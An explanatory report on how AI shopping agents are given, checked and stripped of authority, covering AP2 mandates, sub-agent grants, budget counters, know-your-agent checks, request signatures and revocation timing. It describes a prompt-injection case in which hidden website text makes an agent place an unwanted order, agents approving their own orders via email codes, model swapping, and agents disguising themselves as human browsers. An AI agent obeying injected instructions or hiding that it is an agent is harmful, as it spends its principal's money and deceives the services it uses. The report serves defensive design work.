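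Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies delegation to shopping. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, are now developing it further. AP2 calls its signed permissions "mandates." *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase. An earlier version of AP2 used an Intent Mandate for the conditions and a Cart Mandate for the final basket.

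| Mandate | Contents | Signer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable goods, quantities and sellers | The florist or a trusted provider | The wholesaler |
| Open Payment | Budget and permitted means of payment | The florist or a trusted provider | The companies handling the payment |
| Closed Checkout | One exact order | The agent | The wholesaler |
| Closed Payment | One exact amount, tied to that order | The agent | The companies handling the payment |

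Suppose the florist wants the agent to buy lilies while the shop is busy. The agent drafts the two open mandates. Software that doesn't use a language model displays them to the florist, who approves them with a fingerprint. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

Later, a wholesaler signs an offer of lilies for 310 euros. The agent signs the two closed mandates and includes a hash of the offer in both. The company that holds the florist's card details compares the payment mandates with the budget and releases a payment token. It would refuse to release the token if the lilies cost 900 euros. The wholesaler checks that the order matches its offer and the florist's conditions, then collects the money. The wholesaler and its payment processor issue signed receipts, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

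A florist who is present can skip the open mandates and approve the final order directly. A wholesaler can also insist on direct approval if it isn't sure what the florist wants.

The conditions in a mandate have to be very specific. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a sample mandate allows one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks, all identified by product number. A basket with both pairs of shoes or without socks violates the mandate. The agent can hide individual entries in the list of permitted sellers, so a wholesaler can confirm that it is on the list without seeing which competitors are.

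In another sample, for a pair of gold trainers, the open mandate lasts for one hour, and the agent signs the closed mandate 19 seconds after the open one starts. The key on the open mandate belongs to the agent's provider rather than the user. AP2 allows this if the provider is on the seller's list of trusted companies. The seller then relies on the provider's statement that the user agreed, just as it would with a delegation token from an OpenID Provider.

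The florist can't yet use AP2 to split one shopping list among several wholesalers, because the rules don't allow an agent to divide an open Checkout Mandate between purchases. The specification also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

To stop an agent from spending the same mandate twice, AP2 forbids it from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. Relying on the agent for this is odd, since the specification describes the agent as a potential attacker. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) adds a check at the time of purchase that accepts each mandate only once.

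### Sub-agents with smaller permissions

Suppose purchasing agent 12 starts a sub-agent to buy the lilies. Agent 12 signs a new grant that names the sub-agent's public key and allows it to spend up to 300 euros at wholesaler A by Thursday noon. The sub-agent then signs an order for 280 euros and sends it to the wholesaler, together with its grant and the florist's original token.

The wholesaler starts from the florist's token, which names agent 12's key. That key must have signed the next grant, and the key in that grant must have signed the order. At each step, the new permission must fit inside the previous one. If S₀ is the florist's permission, S₁ the sub-agent's and S₂ that of any further sub-agent, the rule is

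S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂

so that each set of permitted actions contains the next. The amount can stay the same or fall, the list of sellers can only get shorter, and the deadline can only move forward. A sub-agent with a grant for 600 euros would fail at once, even if agent 12's signature were genuine.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey several systems that work this way. One uses Macaroons, a type of token to which a holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove. In some systems, an AI model selects the permissions by comparing them with a description of the task. The cryptography then ensures that a sub-agent has no more authority than its parent, but not that the model chose sensible permissions. MCP and A2A, the emerging industry standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another, cover logins and broad categories of permission (Zhou and Zhang,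 2026), which are less specific than a limit of 300 euros on lilies.

The rule is harder to apply when two organisations describe their permissions differently. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent translate the request into its own terms and send the translation back. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data in plain English. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation, which is read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves the reply, and both sides keep a record.

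### Two grants of 300 euros

Suppose agent 12 gives one sub-agent 300 euros for lilies and another 300 euros for roses. Each grant is smaller than the florist's limit of 500 euros, so each passes the wholesaler's check. If both sub-agents spend everything, the florist pays 600 euros, even though nobody has forged a signature or exceeded a grant. The rule limits each sub-agent's grant to that of its parent, but it doesn't limit what all the sub-agents may spend together.

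Agent 12 could divide the money in advance and give each of them 250 euros. But if the lilies cost 280 euros and the roses 200, the lily order fails even though the florist could afford both. The lily wholesaler also can't tell whether agent 12 has divided the money properly, because it sees only one grant. If agent 12 issues a third grant of 250 euros, by mistake or because somebody has hijacked it, that grant will look as valid as the others.

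A shared counter solves both problems. With a budget B, the counter keeps track of the amount already spent, s, and the amount reserved for orders in progress, r. It accepts a new order for x euros only if

s + r + x ≤ B

The check and the reservation have to happen as a single step. Otherwise, both sub-agents could check at the same moment, see that all 500 euros are available, and each place an order for 300. If the counter handles one request at a time, the lily sub-agent reserves 300 euros and the rose sub-agent finds 200 left. The rose sub-agent can then buy fewer roses or ask the florist for more money.

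In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol designed by their company, ChainIT, that uses such a counter. In their example, a procurement agent may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month with approved suppliers. With $5,000 left for the month, it submits two requests for $4,000 at the same time. Each is within the per-payment limit. The ledger puts them in order, reserves $4,000 for one and rejects the other because only $1,000 remains.

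The system converts the payment into a standard form and computes a hash from the payer, recipient, amount, currency and other details. It issues a credential to pay only after it has checked the hashed payment against the agent's limits and reserved the money. The credential is valid for one payment and lasts between a few seconds and a few minutes. The software that sends the payment calculates the hash again, so a changed account number would stop the payment. In all, ten conditions must hold before any money moves.

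If the connection fails after the agent has submitted a payment, the system has to check whether the payment went through before trying again. Sending it twice could charge the customer twice, and releasing the reserved money too early could let another order spend it. A payment above the agent's limits needs approval from authorised people, but their approval doesn't raise the limits for later payments.

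The procurement agent in ChainIT's example isn't allowed to pass on its authority. The same ledger could still serve the florist's two sub-agents if both had to reserve money from the florist's budget. The ledger would have to be online for every purchase, and every payment would have to go through it. A wholesaler that delivers on account without checking the ledger could still push the total above 500 euros. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that existing payment networks don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so somebody has to build a connection to each one. Their paper was written by ChainIT executives and contains no measurements, so it's unclear how much delay the extra steps would cause.

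Zhou and Zhang describe another system, Bounded Agents, that records earlier actions and remaining budgets. Its guarantee for several agents working together also assumes that it decides on requests one at a time.

### Stolen and shared keys

Some OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief could use a copied token until it expires, which takes a minute in one example from Jones and colleagues and an hour in another. The usual remedy is to tie the token to a key and make the agent sign each request with it, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

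The thief may steal the key as well. To make this harder, Blackburn and colleagues keep an agent's main key in protected hardware or a similarly secure system and use it only to authorise a temporary key for each session. Someone who steals the temporary key can misuse it until the session ends. Other systems keep the credentials away from the agent. In one that Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a precise description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries it out. A hijacked agent then has no password or key to the service that it could leak. The florist's signing key needs the most protection, because a thief who has it can write new delegation tokens with any limits.

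An operator that gives all its sub-agents the same key, to avoid issuing new ones, can't hold them to different permissions. Suppose one sub-agent may only compare prices and another may place orders. The price checker can present the other's grant with a valid signature and place orders too. The wholesaler also can't tell which of them placed an order, and the florist can't cancel one sub-agent's key without stopping both.

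A key can also stay the same while the software behind it changes. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) list this threat as model swapping, where somebody replaces an agent's model with a malicious one after the agent has passed all the checks. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour with the behaviour expected of the model it is supposed to use. The florist's signature would remain valid after the swap because it covers only the original description of the agent.

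### Permissions in plain language

Most people would rather tell an agent to "buy some nice flowers for the wedding, nothing too expensive" than fill in a form with fifteen fields. But "too expensive" has no fixed meaning, and two AI models may interpret it differently. South and colleagues conclude that plain language alone isn't reliable enough to enforce permissions. They recommend strict rules about which resources an agent may use, such as websites, files or accounts, with a plain-language description of the task as additional guidance. An agent that misunderstands the description still can't use an account that the rules exclude.

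An AI model can help write the rules for what an agent may access. In one example, a user lets an agent read and change the folders for "projectAlpha" but not those with financial information. The model lists the permitted folders and blocks one called "financials2023". The user then checks the list and corrects any mistakes.

This makes the permissions easier to write, but the user may miss an error, particularly in a long list. An attacker could also trick the model into writing rules that are too generous. Even correct rules can become outdated. If somebody adds a folder called "financials2024", a rule that blocks only the 2023 folder won't protect it. South and colleagues leave for future work the question of how accurately models translate such instructions.

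Another option is to let the agent ask whenever it is unsure. The florist could approve routine orders in advance and get a message about anything unusual. But people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading them, so the agent has to ask only about cases that matter. Those cases are difficult to identify, and a dangerous request that looks routine will get through.

### Valid signatures on orders nobody wanted

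Suppose wholesaler B's website contains hidden instructions for visiting agents to buy its oldest roses at full price. The florist's agent follows them and orders 490 euros' worth. The agent is genuine, the key is where it should be, the roses are on the list, and the order is within the budget, so every check succeeds even though the florist would never have agreed to the purchase.

Cryptography cannot detect this, because the signature shows only that the agent's key approved the order. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that tying credentials to a key doesn't stop malicious code already running inside the legitimate agent, and that their protocol doesn't eliminate the risk of someone hijacking an agent that can still use its key. Whether the florist, the software company or the wholesaler should pay for the roses is a question of liability.

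Narrow permissions at least limit the loss. With the florist's token and a working counter, an attacker can waste up to 500 euros on flowers from three wholesalers, but cannot have them sent to another address. If the florist had specified fresh white roses by product number and set a maximum price, the attack would probably have failed. But each extra condition also makes the agent more likely to miss a good offer that the florist forgot to allow.

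ChainIT's protocol adds a human check for unusual payments, such as those to a new recipient or above a certain amount. The person approves the exact payment, so a hijacked agent cannot show one order on the screen and send another. The rose order would not have triggered this check, because it was small and the wholesaler was already on the list.

Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping information separate from authority. An agent may learn from a web page what roses cost, but nothing on the page should be able to expand what the agent may do. In the roses case, however, the hidden text only had to influence how the agent used the authority it already had.

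Researchers have only begun to study such attacks on payment systems for agents. AP2 relies on A2A for messages between agents and on MCP for access to tools, and an attacker could use either to reach the shopping agent. *Beyond the Mandate* (Louck et al., 2026), an August analysis of AP2's security, found no earlier study of how threats to those two protocols carry over to AP2. Zhou and Zhang want future tests to measure what an agent could have done without permission as well as what it did. For example, an agent might buy the right lilies in every trial while holding a token that would let it spend the whole 500 euros on something else.

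## Know-your-agent checks when an agent arrives

When the florist's agent sends an order, the wholesaler has to decide whether to accept it. The checks at this point are usually called "know your agent", or KYA. The name echoes the know-your-customer rules that regulators have imposed on banks for decades to prevent money laundering. John Thornhill makes this comparison in The Straits Times' *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026).

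Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, credits the phrase "know your agent" to a 2025 paper on identity for agents that use blockchain services, written by Tomer Jordi Chaffer, a law student at McGill University. Birch and Hoffart (2025), in *Know your agent*, also used it in a banking journal. They argued that banks, which already check customers, businesses and employees, would also have to check customers' agents.

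A bank that opens an account has one customer to identify, while the wholesaler has to consider the florist, the software company that runs the agent, and the AI model, which the software company could replace overnight. KYA proposals differ mainly in how many of these they cover.

### Four things to know about an agent

The narrowest proposals check only which company sent the request. In the briefing *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) adds a check on what the user allowed. He also wants each service to limit what a request can do, whoever sent it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists five checks, including what the agent is technically able to do and who can pause it or dispute its actions.

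Quadri's own system, also called KYA, mostly checks the agent's software and conduct. It computes a hash of the approved configuration, so a new model or an extra tool shows up as a mismatch. It also keeps trust scores for agents and people. If an agent starts a sub-agent that misbehaves, the first agent loses trust too, which makes it harder to avoid a penalty by delegating misconduct. The system detected 89% of 1,200 simulated attacks. But it needs data from inside the agent's software, so the software company could use it and the wholesaler could not.

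*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test report for each deployed agent. The report would state how independently the agent works, where it works, which actions it is permitted to take and which controls apply. A bank could write the report itself, test the agent in its own systems, or have an independent assessor repeat the tests. A new model or new permissions could make the report invalid. The report would mainly show whether the agent works reliably, and the paper treats identity as a separate layer.

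A wholesaler might also want to know an agent's track record. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, call the analogy with customer checks and credit scores "fundamentally incomplete". A person's reputation informs strangers and gives that person a reason to behave better, and they argue that language model agents lack the grounding this requires. Their objection is weaker against a check on the florist, who has a reputation to lose.

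### One order, check by check

Suppose agent 12 orders 280 euros' worth of lilies from wholesaler A on Thursday at noon. In Loosemore's scheme, the wholesaler first checks who sent the request, then what the florist allowed, and finally whether the order is within the wholesaler's own limits. If the order passes all three checks, the wholesaler fills it and issues a receipt. Otherwise, it refuses the order and gives a reason.

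**The signature on the request.** Web Bot Auth, a draft standard by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, adds three lines to an ordinary web request. For the lily order, they might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.software.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
   "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig");
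   created=1796299200; expires=1796299260;
   keyid="NFcW..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k7Qx...:
```

The first line contains the web address where the software company publishes its public keys. The second lists the parts of the request the signature covers, the 60-second period when it is valid, and the key used to make it. The third is the signature.

The draft requires the signature to cover little more than the name of the receiving website. Anyone who intercepted such a signature on a request for a price list could attach it to an order for lilies until it expired, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. The signature in the example above also covers the type of request ("@method"), the page ("@path") and a hash of the order itself ("content-digest"), so changing the order makes the signature invalid. To stop somebody from sending the identical order twice, the wholesaler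 can require a random number that it accepts only once.

The wholesaler's server visits the address in the first line and downloads a list of public keys from a fixed location there. It uses the key named in the request to check the signature, and keeps a copy of the list for later orders. It has to store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise, a fraudster could publish a key at one address, sign a request with it, and claim to be sending the request from another.

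If the address doesn't respond, the wholesaler can't tell whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major recommend recording this as "unverified", separately from "verified" and "invalid", because a broken server is not evidence of fraud. Many websites leave signature checks to the companies that carry their traffic. Akamai, for example, checks the signature before the request reaches the site, and the site's owner chooses whether to allow, delay, challenge or block verified agents.

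A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up a new one.

The software company may sign requests for thousands of shops, so the wholesaler still has to follow the chain of signatures from the florist's delegation token to the agent that placed the order.

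Web Bot Auth can't replace this chain. It allows several signatures on one request, for example from an agent and from the remote browser the agent uses. But the second signature shows only that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it. Meunier and Major leave who authorised whom to a later specification.

To check that the agent has permission for this order, the wholesaler compares the order with the limits in the token and confirms that the florist hasn't cancelled the token. Neither step necessarily requires the florist's name. As Flanagan points out, a service can establish that an agent has the authority to do something without learning who granted it. A wholesaler that has already been paid might accept this, but one that delivers on credit would want to know whom to bill.

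**The wholesaler's own limits.** The florist's token allows 500 euros, but the wholesaler might accept no more than 300 from a new customer. It could also ask the florist to confirm again before it changes a delivery address. Loosemore includes this third check because a hijacked agent, unlike a well-behaved one, won't respect its permission.

**The receipt.** The wholesaler records the order and the evidence it checked, and sends a receipt to the florist, who can then challenge the order or stop the agent. It should go to the florist directly, since a hijacked agent could simply delete it. Such records seem to be in short supply. In a February 2026 survey of 300 business leaders by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident, according to Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers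 for it?*

### Which schemes reach the principal

Four schemes have attracted particular attention, and they cover different parts of this sequence.

| Scheme | What a successful check proves | Who can check | Does it reach the principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A key published at a certain web address signed the request | Any website | No |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has approved sent the request | Merchants that support it | Indirectly, through the shopper's account or card |
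| KYA-OS | Which agent is acting, for which person, with which permission | Any service that supports it | Yes, if the credential names a verified person |
| China's GB/Z 185-2026 | Which agent is connecting | Connected agents and services | Depends on the records behind the agent's code |

Web Bot Auth usually identifies a provider, and a provider's signature can be a weak clue to who directs an agent when anyone can use the provider's service. In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare treats its URL Scanner as a "verified bot" because the scanner's owner directs what it does. It doesn't give that status to Browser Rendering, the rented browser on which the scanner runs, because other customers also direct that browser. The florist's agent is more like the rented browser.

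Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released in October 2025, uses the same kind of request signature as Web Bot Auth, with a label that distinguishes browsing from paying. A merchant checks the signature against the key of an agent approved by Visa. The agent can also send payment details and signed information about the shopper, which helps the merchant recognise an existing customer. This gives the merchant more than a provider's name. If the merchant doesn't already know the florist, though, the bank that issued the card provides the link to a legal person.

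KYA-OS is the most ambitious of the four. Vouched, an identity verification company, donated it to an industry group in March 2026, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. The first of its three levels uses ordinary login tokens, so companies can start with the systems they have. The second adds delegation credentials, revocation and decentralised identifiers, which let an agent prove control of a key without a central registry. The third adds permanent audit records and management of an agent's identity from creation to retirement.

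In early demonstrations, agents bought goods while the merchant verified the agent, the human buyer and the buyer's permission. The foundation has published no figures on how many merchants use KYA-OS. A verifier still depends on whoever originally checked the buyer's identity.

China's market regulator released its AI agent standards on 26 June 2026. According to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), the seven parts range from overall architecture to identity codes and tool use, and aim to create a single identity management framework for all agents. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes the standards as a common way for agents to identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and call on tools. The GB/Z prefix marks them as technical guidance, which companies don't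 have to follow.

The codes, which the press called "digital ID cards", would link an agent to its principal only if the registry also recorded whose agent it is and somebody verified that person or company. The design in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* adds both steps.

### Standards still under discussion

A wholesaler could not yet buy a finished system for all these checks. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no technical standard covered the whole life of a delegation. NIST's agent identity project was still collecting comments in November.

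The IETF has made the most progress on the first check. Its Web Bot Auth working group published the draft by Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google) on 1 September 2026. The group that maintains OAuth met online several times that month to discuss whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that discussing a proposal doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

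In November, at the IETF's 127th meeting in San Francisco, this group held a joint session with the group that works on identities for running software. Flanagan reported that they discussed a confusion in OAuth between a piece of software and a particular copy of it. For the wholesaler, this is the difference between "the software company's purchasing agent" and "agent 12".

A session at the same meeting called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, covered records of what agents do. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to form a working group. The agenda set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the group's scope and draft charter, listed privacy and the difference between logging and auditing as topics, and banned presentations of technical solutions. Standards for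 the receipt are therefore at a much earlier stage than standards for the signature.

### How many agents identify themselves

Few agents pass even the first check. In the third quarter of 2026, 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose Labs considered legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Stojan reported that Arkose classified 77.4% of all agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots.

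Out of every 1,000 agent sessions, 774 were legitimate, and about 18 of those identified themselves. A website that followed the rule "no signature, no entry", as in Loosemore's diagram, would have turned away the other 756. It may not have been able to trace even the 18 to a principal. Arkose Labs also describes them as sessions with a verified signature, and a Web Bot Auth signature leads only to a web address.

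These figures depend on how Arkose recognises agents and decides which are legitimate. Arkose Labs' *Your customers brought an agent* describes doing this with device data, mouse movements, network information and challenges. The company judges an agent's intent by its behaviour rather than its identity, so a fraudster's agent that behaves like a customer's could count as legitimate. The figures also leave out agents that Arkose fails to notice, which would make the true share of undisclosed agents even higher. The data come from Arkose's customers, often from their login pages, and the company makes its money from detecting agents that don't identify themselves.

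Arkose Labs lists ChatGPT's agent among those that never identify themselves, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents by independent researchers, found that it was the only one of the 30 to sign its requests. If Arkose counted signed ChatGPT sessions as undisclosed, its percentage is too high.

The index still supports the general picture. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI. Six imitated the Chrome browser and used home or local internet addresses, and one company advertised that its agent browses "like a human". But the index gives each product equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. It also relies on documentation, so it could miss agents that identify themselves but whose makers haven't documented this.

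More companies have adopted signatures since then. CHEQ, another security vendor, lists Shopify as using them from May 2026 and Google from June. It also lists an Amazon service that lets agents use a browser. But Google's signatures identify its bots and crawlers, which don't place orders for businesses such as florists.

Agents that don't sign may be growing faster. Meta released Muse, a personal agent, free to US consumers on 8 September. Over the next four weeks, Arkose Labs recorded a 35-fold increase in Muse sessions, and Muse overtook every other agent the company tracks. Arkose Labs gives no starting number, and a new product can easily multiply from a small base. Still, if most new users choose agents like Muse, the share of agents that identify themselves could fall even as more companies adopt the standard.

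### Agents that look like the customer

Suppose the florist installs an agent on the shop's computer and stays logged in to the wholesaler's website. The agent opens the browser, fills the basket and clicks "order". The wholesaler receives the same cookies, account name and device information as when the florist orders by hand. The agent hasn't identified itself separately, so the wholesaler has no signature or delegation token to check.

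Some cloud agents are almost as hard to recognise. Muse runs on Meta's servers, stores its users' login details and types them into the ordinary login form. It also imitates human mouse movements. In October it began reaching websites through home and mobile internet providers, so a website can no longer identify it by its network address.

Websites can look for small differences between how agents and people behave. Arkose found that Muse's pointer accelerates instantly and slows down smoothly, with a regularity that no human produces. Manus, another agent, moves the pointer in a perfectly straight line. In tests by Akamai, agents often paused for two or three seconds between mouse movements while they worked out what to do next. But Akamai's model also misclassified some people as agents, typically those who opened a page, clicked one link and left, as someone who already knows what they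 want might do.

Agents' makers can also remove such clues once they know about them. Arkose assumes that each of its detection methods will become less reliable over time, and regularly runs the major agents itself to see what has changed. Even perfect detection would tell the wholesaler only that software had placed the order, not whether it was acting for the florist or for a thief with the florist's password.

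Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person, an agent or somebody trying to hide. Even if a law required agents to sign their requests, a website would struggle to notice agents that didn't.

Loosemore therefore recommends that services plan for agents they can't recognise. They should no longer treat a valid login as proof that a person is at the keyboard, only as evidence that somebody controls the account. Harmless requests can go ahead as before. For anything that matters, the service should set a spending cap, ask the customer to confirm, send a receipt and provide a way to undo the action. The wholesaler might let any logged-in visitor compare prices and place orders of up to 300 euros for delivery to the shop. It might hold larger orders, or those with a new address, until the florist confirms them.

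The confirmation only helps if the agent can't give it. An agent that can read the florist's email could copy a code from a message and approve its own order. A fingerprint check on the florist's phone would be safer if the phone shows the actual order and the agent doesn't control the phone. The wholesaler also has to choose limits that ordinary orders rarely reach.

Limits on single actions do little against large numbers of reasonable requests. Loosemore describes a Dutch municipality where objections to property tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service that files them. The cases he has collected so far involve people and companies using AI, not autonomous agents. An agent with valid permission from each homeowner would pass every check, and the municipality would still need enough staff to answer the objections it filed.

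## Revoking a credential and stopping an agent

On Thursday afternoon, the florist reads a receipt from wholesaler B and finds that agent 12 has bought 490 euros' worth of old roses. The agent's delegation token doesn't expire until Friday evening, but the florist can revoke it, ending its validity early. Wholesalers that check whether a token has been revoked should then refuse further orders, but they may take a while to find out, and some of the agent's work may continue anyway.

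### What to revoke, and who may do it

| What ends | What it stops | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| One delegation token | The wedding purchase | The florist |
| Agent 12's key | Everything agent 12 does, under any token | The florist or the software company |
| A grant to a sub-agent | That sub-agent and any others that depend on it | Agent 12 or the florist |
| The florist's identity credential | Every agent bound to the florist | The identity provider, on its own initiative or under a court order |

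Cancelling the token is enough if the florist only wants to end this purchase. If somebody has stolen the agent's key, the key must be revoked too, because the thief could use it with another token. Wholesaler B can't revoke anything the florist signed. It can refuse to deal with agent 12, but that protects only wholesaler B.

A revocation needs a signature, or anyone could shut down a competitor's agents. In Saavedra Martinez's proposal, the issuer or a governing authority updates the register of valid credentials. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) requires a signature from the organisation that granted the permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal register of agents in which several events can trigger revocation, including an instruction from the principal, a breach of contract, a ruling by a binding authority, or an agent copying itself without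 registration.

### How long a revoked agent can carry on

The number of requests that still get through is

N = r × T

where r is the number of requests per second and T is the number of seconds before the verifier notices the revocation. An agent that sends 20 requests a second can send 6,000 in five minutes. A person who clicks once every ten seconds would manage 30.

The formula doesn't measure harm. Most of the 6,000 requests might only ask for prices, and a working spending counter would still limit total spending to 500 euros. The formula also leaves out the time before anyone revokes the token. If the florist takes an hour to read the receipt, the agent can send 72,000 requests in that hour.

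The simplest way to keep T small is to issue short-lived tokens. The agent gets a token that lasts five minutes and returns to the issuer for each new one. The issuer revokes the agent's permission by refusing to issue another token. The wholesaler only has to read the expiry time, so it can check the token offline without the issuer learning where the agent shops. But a token the agent already holds keeps working until it expires.

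With a live status query, the wholesaler sends the token's number to the issuer and asks whether it is still valid. The wholesaler may reuse each answer for a few seconds to reduce traffic. In a test reported in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), software that checked for revocations every five seconds took an average of 2.6 seconds, and at most 5.2 seconds, to start refusing requests. Live queries also show the issuer which wholesaler is dealing with which agent, and when. Saavedra Martinez wants status checks that reveal neither the principal nor the verifier.

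The issuer can instead publish a signed list of all revoked tokens, perhaps every hour. The wholesaler downloads the whole list and looks up the token on its own computer, so the issuer sees the download but not which token it checked. The wholesaler can keep using the list if the issuer goes offline, but it won't learn of new revocations until it gets the next list.

The strictest method is to check the agent's credential at every request. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, the agent creates a new proof for each request to a service that requires one, and revocation takes effect at the next request the service verifies. Services that don't require proofs may continue to accept the agent.

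For an agent that sends 20 requests a second, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Requests that can still pass | If the issuer goes offline | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | Up to 6,000 | Works until the token expires | When the agent renews |
| Status query every five seconds | About 100 | Works for a few seconds | Which wholesaler the agent uses, and when |
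| List published every hour | Up to 72,000 | Works with the last list | Who downloads the list |
| Fresh status query at every call | Only those already under way | Stops | The time and place of every request |

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting how many times a token can be used instead of how long it lasts. If a token is good for 50 requests, a revoked agent can make at most 50 more, however fast it works. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated an agent that made 100 requests per time step. With tokens that lasted 60 steps, 6,000 unauthorised requests got through. Checking for revocation every 23 steps let through 2,400, a notice sent immediately but received five steps later let through 500, and the 50-use limit let through 50.

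The simulated agent worked at a constant speed, so these results mostly confirm the arithmetic. In a second scenario with slower agents, all four methods let through between 15 and 35 requests on average, and the use limit was no better than the others. The use limit also forces the agent to renew its token after every 50 requests. Parakhin acknowledges that a hijacker could choose the 50 most damaging requests.

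### What happened with website certificates

The web has already tried several of these methods. A website's certificate confirms that a public key belongs to that site, and the certificate authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, for instance if someone steals the matching private key. Browsers used to check for revocation by sending the authority a live query, often through a system called OCSP.

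They also had to decide what to do when a status query got no answer. Rejecting the certificate is known as "hard-fail" and accepting it as "soft-fail". Browsers chose soft-fail. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Google Chrome developer, explains why. A Wi-Fi network with a login page may block all other traffic, including status queries, until the user has logged in, so under hard-fail the login page itself might not open. An outage at one certificate authority would also make its customers' websites unreachable.

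But an attacker who can intercept a connection to a website can usually block the status query too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. ImperialViolet compared soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The queries were also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. Chrome's developers planned to replace them with a list of important revocations, sent to browsers through the update system. An attacker would then have to block every update from the moment of revocation, instead of one query during the attack.

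According to ImperialViolet (2014), everyone was still using soft-fail two years later. OCSP answers were also typically valid for a few days, so a successful query could still return old information.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, ended its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason, because each query showed the authority which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The service also carried a heavy load, about 340 billion queries a month at its peak that year.

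Certificate authorities have since turned to shorter lifetimes. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, concedes in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* that revocation "doesn't work very well". Its six-day certificates don't include an address for checking revocation. Most Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days, but Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets a maximum of 45 days by February 2028. An industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029.

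A six-day lifetime would be far too long for a fast agent, which could send more than ten million requests in that time. But agents can renew their tokens automatically, so lifetimes of a few minutes are practical. Hard-fail is also easier for a wholesaler's server than for a laptop on hotel Wi-Fi, because the server normally has a reliable connection. The system in *Sovereign Execution Broker* uses hard-fail, refusing every request once its stored status information has expired and it can't get an update.

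With hard-fail, an outage at a large issuer would stop thousands of legitimate agents at once. A wholesaler could limit the damage by using hard-fail only for orders and soft-fail for price enquiries.

### Revocation down a chain of sub-agents

Suppose agent 12 and the shop's restocking agent use the same sub-agent to arrange deliveries. When the florist revokes agent 12's permission, a simple cascade cancels everything below agent 12, including the delivery sub-agent. The restocking agent then loses its deliveries, although it has done nothing wrong.

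*VERA* avoids this by revoking only the agents that have no other valid source of authority. If G is the network of all delegations and e is the one the florist withdraws, the agents that should lose their authority are

T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace their permission back to a principal, and the backslash means "except". The delivery sub-agent can still trace its permission through the restocking agent, so it isn't in T. This assumes that one valid source of permission is enough, so a company that requires two managers to approve an agent would need a different rule.

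If the restocking agent withdraws its permission at the same moment, the system has to consider both withdrawals together. If it handled them separately, it would treat the other source as still in place each time, and the delivery sub-agent would wrongly stay active.

A cascade can also stop too early. If agent 12 delegated work to a sub-agent run by another company, a cascade that covers only the software company's own records will miss it. Liu, Yu and Jiang examined 25 combinations of workflows and inputs in LangGraph, a program for building agents. In 13 of them, agents shared a sub-agent, and in eight the sharing crossed company boundaries. Their rule preserved all 320 shared sub-agents that a simple cascade would have cut off even though they had another valid permission. The tests replayed workflows, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen in practice.

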